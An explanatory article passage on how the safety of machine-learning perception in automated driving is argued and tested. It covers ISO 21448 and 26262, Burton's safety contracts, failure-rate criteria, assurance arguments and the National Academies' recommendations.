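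In June 2026, ISO also began a technical report on applying the specification to practical cases. A second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The draft's scope includes remote assistance that affects a vehicle's decisions, as in the Austin school-bus incident. The 2022 edition and the 2024 specification remain current until the new documents appear.

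### Burton's safety contract

Burton expresses the problem mathematically. A safety contract consists of assumptions A about the operating conditions and guarantees G about the output. A system M fulfils the contract if

for every input i: if A(i) is true, then G(i, M(i)) is true

For the stop-sign detector, A might require a clean camera and a sign within 80 metres, and G might require the detector to place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. Nobody can check every possible image, and some errors will always remain. Burton therefore requires only a high enough probability of success. If P(i) is the probability of meeting input i in operation, the condition is

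[Σ P(i) over inputs that satisfy A and G] / [Σ P(i) over inputs that satisfy A] ≥ AC

where AC is the acceptance criterion. Nobody knows P(i) exactly, so engineers use a measured failure rate as a proxy:

λ = (test inputs that satisfy A but not G) / (test inputs that satisfy A)

The next step is to check whether 1 − λ reaches AC. This calculation gives every test input the same weight, so it can mislead when the test contains the wrong proportion of inputs that are more likely to cause failure.

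Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, tested a network that recognises stop signs. It missed 3.33% of them in the original images and 32.6% after they added artificial snow. Suppose AC is 95%. A test without snow gives a success rate of 96.7%, and the network passes. But if a tenth of the signs on the road are as hard to recognise as the snowy ones, the true failure rate is

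0.9 × 3.33% + 0.1 × 32.6% ≈ 6.3%

and the network falls short of the criterion, with a success rate of 93.7%.

The manufacturer could instead exclude snow from the assumptions. The same network would then pass, but the car would have to recognise snow and stop using the network. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that a machine-learning component used to recognise the limits of the car's operating domain will make errors too.

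### Four kinds of evidence for one detector

Burton argues that a measured failure rate usually needs support from other evidence. He describes four categories of evidence, which the following table applies to the stop-sign detector.

| Category | What engineers examine | Stop-sign detector |
|---|---|---|
| Direct measurement | How often the system breaks its contract | Share of signs missed on representative roads |
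| Effects of the model's insufficiencies | How errors are distributed and what triggers them | Miss rates in snow, fog and glare, and how long misses last |
| Measures during operation | How many dangerous errors the rest of the system catches | A map of stop signs and a monitor for unfamiliar images |
| Measures during design | Whether changes to the data, model or operating conditions reduce the errors | More images of snowy signs, a different network or a ban on driving in snow |

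Burton sets a target for each property of the model and a required diagnostic coverage for each class of error. Diagnostic coverage is the share of errors that safety measures catch during operation. Suppose a detector misses 100 traffic signs, 80 of them faded and 20 of them temporary signs at roadworks. A map that includes 76 of the faded signs and none of the temporary ones gives 76% coverage overall but no protection against the errors at roadworks.

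Sahu and Carlan also tried a monitor that rejects images if they produce unfamiliar activity inside the network. Among the snowy images it accepted, the miss rate fell to 7.9%. The car would need another way to find the signs in the rejected images.

Burton's own example is a pedestrian detector that must find each pedestrian within a critical range often and accurately enough in any sequence of N images to avoid a collision. If N is 10 and one detection is enough, detector A almost never fails this criterion, while detector B fails it for 1% of pedestrians, even though both fictional detectors have 99% accuracy.

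The categories also help developers decide which errors to reduce. Burton notes that later processing can often filter out occasional false alarms but may have more trouble detecting a missed pedestrian. Developers might therefore accept more false alarms to reduce misses. He acknowledges that inferring safety from all this evidence still requires a "leap of faith", which engineers should make as small as possible.

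### A catalogue of safety concerns

Engineers also need to know which insufficiencies to look for. Abrecht and colleagues, who work at the car supplier Bosch, list fourteen "safety concerns" about neural networks in driving perception:

| Source | Safety concerns |
|---|---|
| The open world | Operating conditions too complex to specify fully; incomplete coverage of them; changes over time |
| Data | Leakage between training and test data; poor labels; biases; differences between the development data and real sensor data |
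| The network | Side effects of design and training choices; unreliable confidence estimates; brittleness; behaviour that people cannot explain |
| Evaluation | Mismatches between intention, specification and implementation; scores that ignore safety; unknown performance in rare cases |

Several of these can make a test score misleading. For example, if nearly identical frames from one video are in both the training and test data, the network may score well on the test without learning to handle new scenes. A score for correct outputs may also leave out how long the network takes, although a late detection can be as dangerous as a missed one.

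The categories help a company assign concerns to the right teams. They don't show how likely each concern is to cause harm, and Abrecht and colleagues deliberately leave detailed remedies to other work. An earlier version had only nine concerns, so the list may grow again. It works better as a set of questions than as proof that engineers have considered everything.

### A hazard without a safety level

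Engineers may also overlook a component because of its safety rating. ISO 26262 rates hazards caused by malfunctions by their severity, how often the situation occurs and how easily people can control it. Higher risks get a safety level from A to D. Lower risks are rated "QM" (quality management), which means the standard assigns no safety level. Abbaspour and colleagues object to the belief that a QM component cannot create a hazard.

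One example is a driver-assistance system that allows hands-off driving only on motorways. The car is on a similar road beside a motorway, but its perception software places it on the motorway. The system offers hands-off driving, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane and hits something. The example's ISO 26262 analysis rates unintended activation as QM, partly because the driver remains responsible. ISO 21448, however, requires an assessment of the remaining risk because people could be injured and the car is difficult to control in this situation.

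The two results do not conflict, because ISO 26262 rates malfunctions and nothing has malfunctioned here. The example is constructed, and Abbaspour and colleagues assume that its risk exceeds the acceptance criterion. It shows why the QM rating should not end the analysis, but not how often QM components cause accidents.

They then derive requirements for the software that recognises where the system may operate: at least 99% accuracy, and no more than one false classification in ten hours of continuous operation. If the software classifies the road five times a second, it makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. With 99% accuracy, 1,800 of them could be wrong, so the ten-hour limit is far stricter if each error counts separately.

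Engineers still have to connect even the stricter limit to the risk of harm. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. Keeping collisions below one per million kilometres would then require that fewer than one error in 1,000 lead to a collision. Engineers would need evidence about drivers and the rest of the car to show this.

### Can an assurance argument be wrong?

An assurance argument can be persuasive but wrong. Sahu and Carlan also tested a network that labels railway scenes. According to a coverage measure, the test images included 712 of 714 possible pairs of labels, or 99.7%. The labels did not include fog, so this figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the images covered the operating conditions. When Sahu and Carlan added artificial fog, the average overlap between the network's output and the correct regions fell from 58% to 44%.

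Defenders of assurance arguments can reply that the written argument makes such a gap easier to find. A reviewer who sees the list of weather labels, rather than only a score, can ask about fog. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* describes a method that adds a separate argument about confidence, which gives reasons to trust the evidence, the stated context and each inference, and records the remaining doubts. Pointing to the written argument is a good defence if the reviewers understand the operating conditions and are free to reject the argument. The paper acknowledges that attempts to express overall confidence as a number still depend on subjective judgements.

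Unknown conditions are harder to deal with because nobody can list or count them. The Fraunhofer paper adds that a confidence interval does not cover doubts about whether engineers understand the environment. ISO 21448 requires an argument that the remaining risk from unknown conditions is acceptable, followed by monitoring, but it does not require a count of them.

Monitoring can be used to estimate how often new triggering conditions occur. The Good–Turing method estimates the chance that the next observation will be of a new type from the share of observations whose type has occurred only once. If a fleet records 1,000 hazardous events and 40 of them have a triggering condition that occurred only once, about 4% of the next events should have a new triggering condition. This assumes that the fleet recognises hazardous events and that conditions remain stable. The estimate does not predict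 how severe the new events will be.

Numerical targets remain necessary because two equally well-written arguments can describe cars with very different risks. Developers can also use targets to decide when to make changes. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest tightening the requirements if the observed risk is too high, for example by raising the minimum confidence for continued operation from 0.80 to 0.85. Burton expects safety cases for machine learning to include statistical arguments about the remaining failure rate.

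The standards leave much of this work to developers. Sahu and Carlan criticise ISO 21448 for requiring data that represent the real world without giving practical guidance on how to collect them. ISO/PAS 8800 goes further by setting out a life cycle for datasets, from requirements to maintenance. Burton argues that no single set of methods will suit every application. This is a reasonable defence of flexible standards, but flexibility also lets two manufacturers follow the same standard with quite different tests and thresholds.

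### The National Academies' research view

The National Academies conclude that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards, partly because their statistical assumptions discount rare events. Training usually minimises average error, so a network can improve in common situations by getting worse in rare ones. The National Academies suggest dividing the operating domain into scenarios and requiring lower error rates where mistakes could cause more harm. Developers would then collect training data to reach the required accuracy in each scenario.

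A separate team should collect its own data for verification. The report also suggests having several teams write the requirements independently and treating their agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid. Knight and Leveson's experiment with 27 programs is a reason for caution, because separate teams can overlook the same thing.

The report describes the catalogue of scenarios as "exhaustive", but it also says that systems in an open world will encounter things their developers did not expect. Each component would therefore need a detector for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers can test such a detector on objects they left out of training, but they cannot check before deployment whether these resemble the unexpected objects the system will encounter in use. The National Academies propose that engineers continually collect data on each new kind of object, retrain the system and adapt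 its behaviour.

A car can also protect people from some objects that no one has identified yet. The report recommends that the car slow down and look again if it cannot recognise something 100 metres ahead. If the object is new and seems able to move, the car should keep well away from it. The Uber test car in Tempe instead classified Elaine Herzberg as "other" and did not respond to her until she was partly in its lane.
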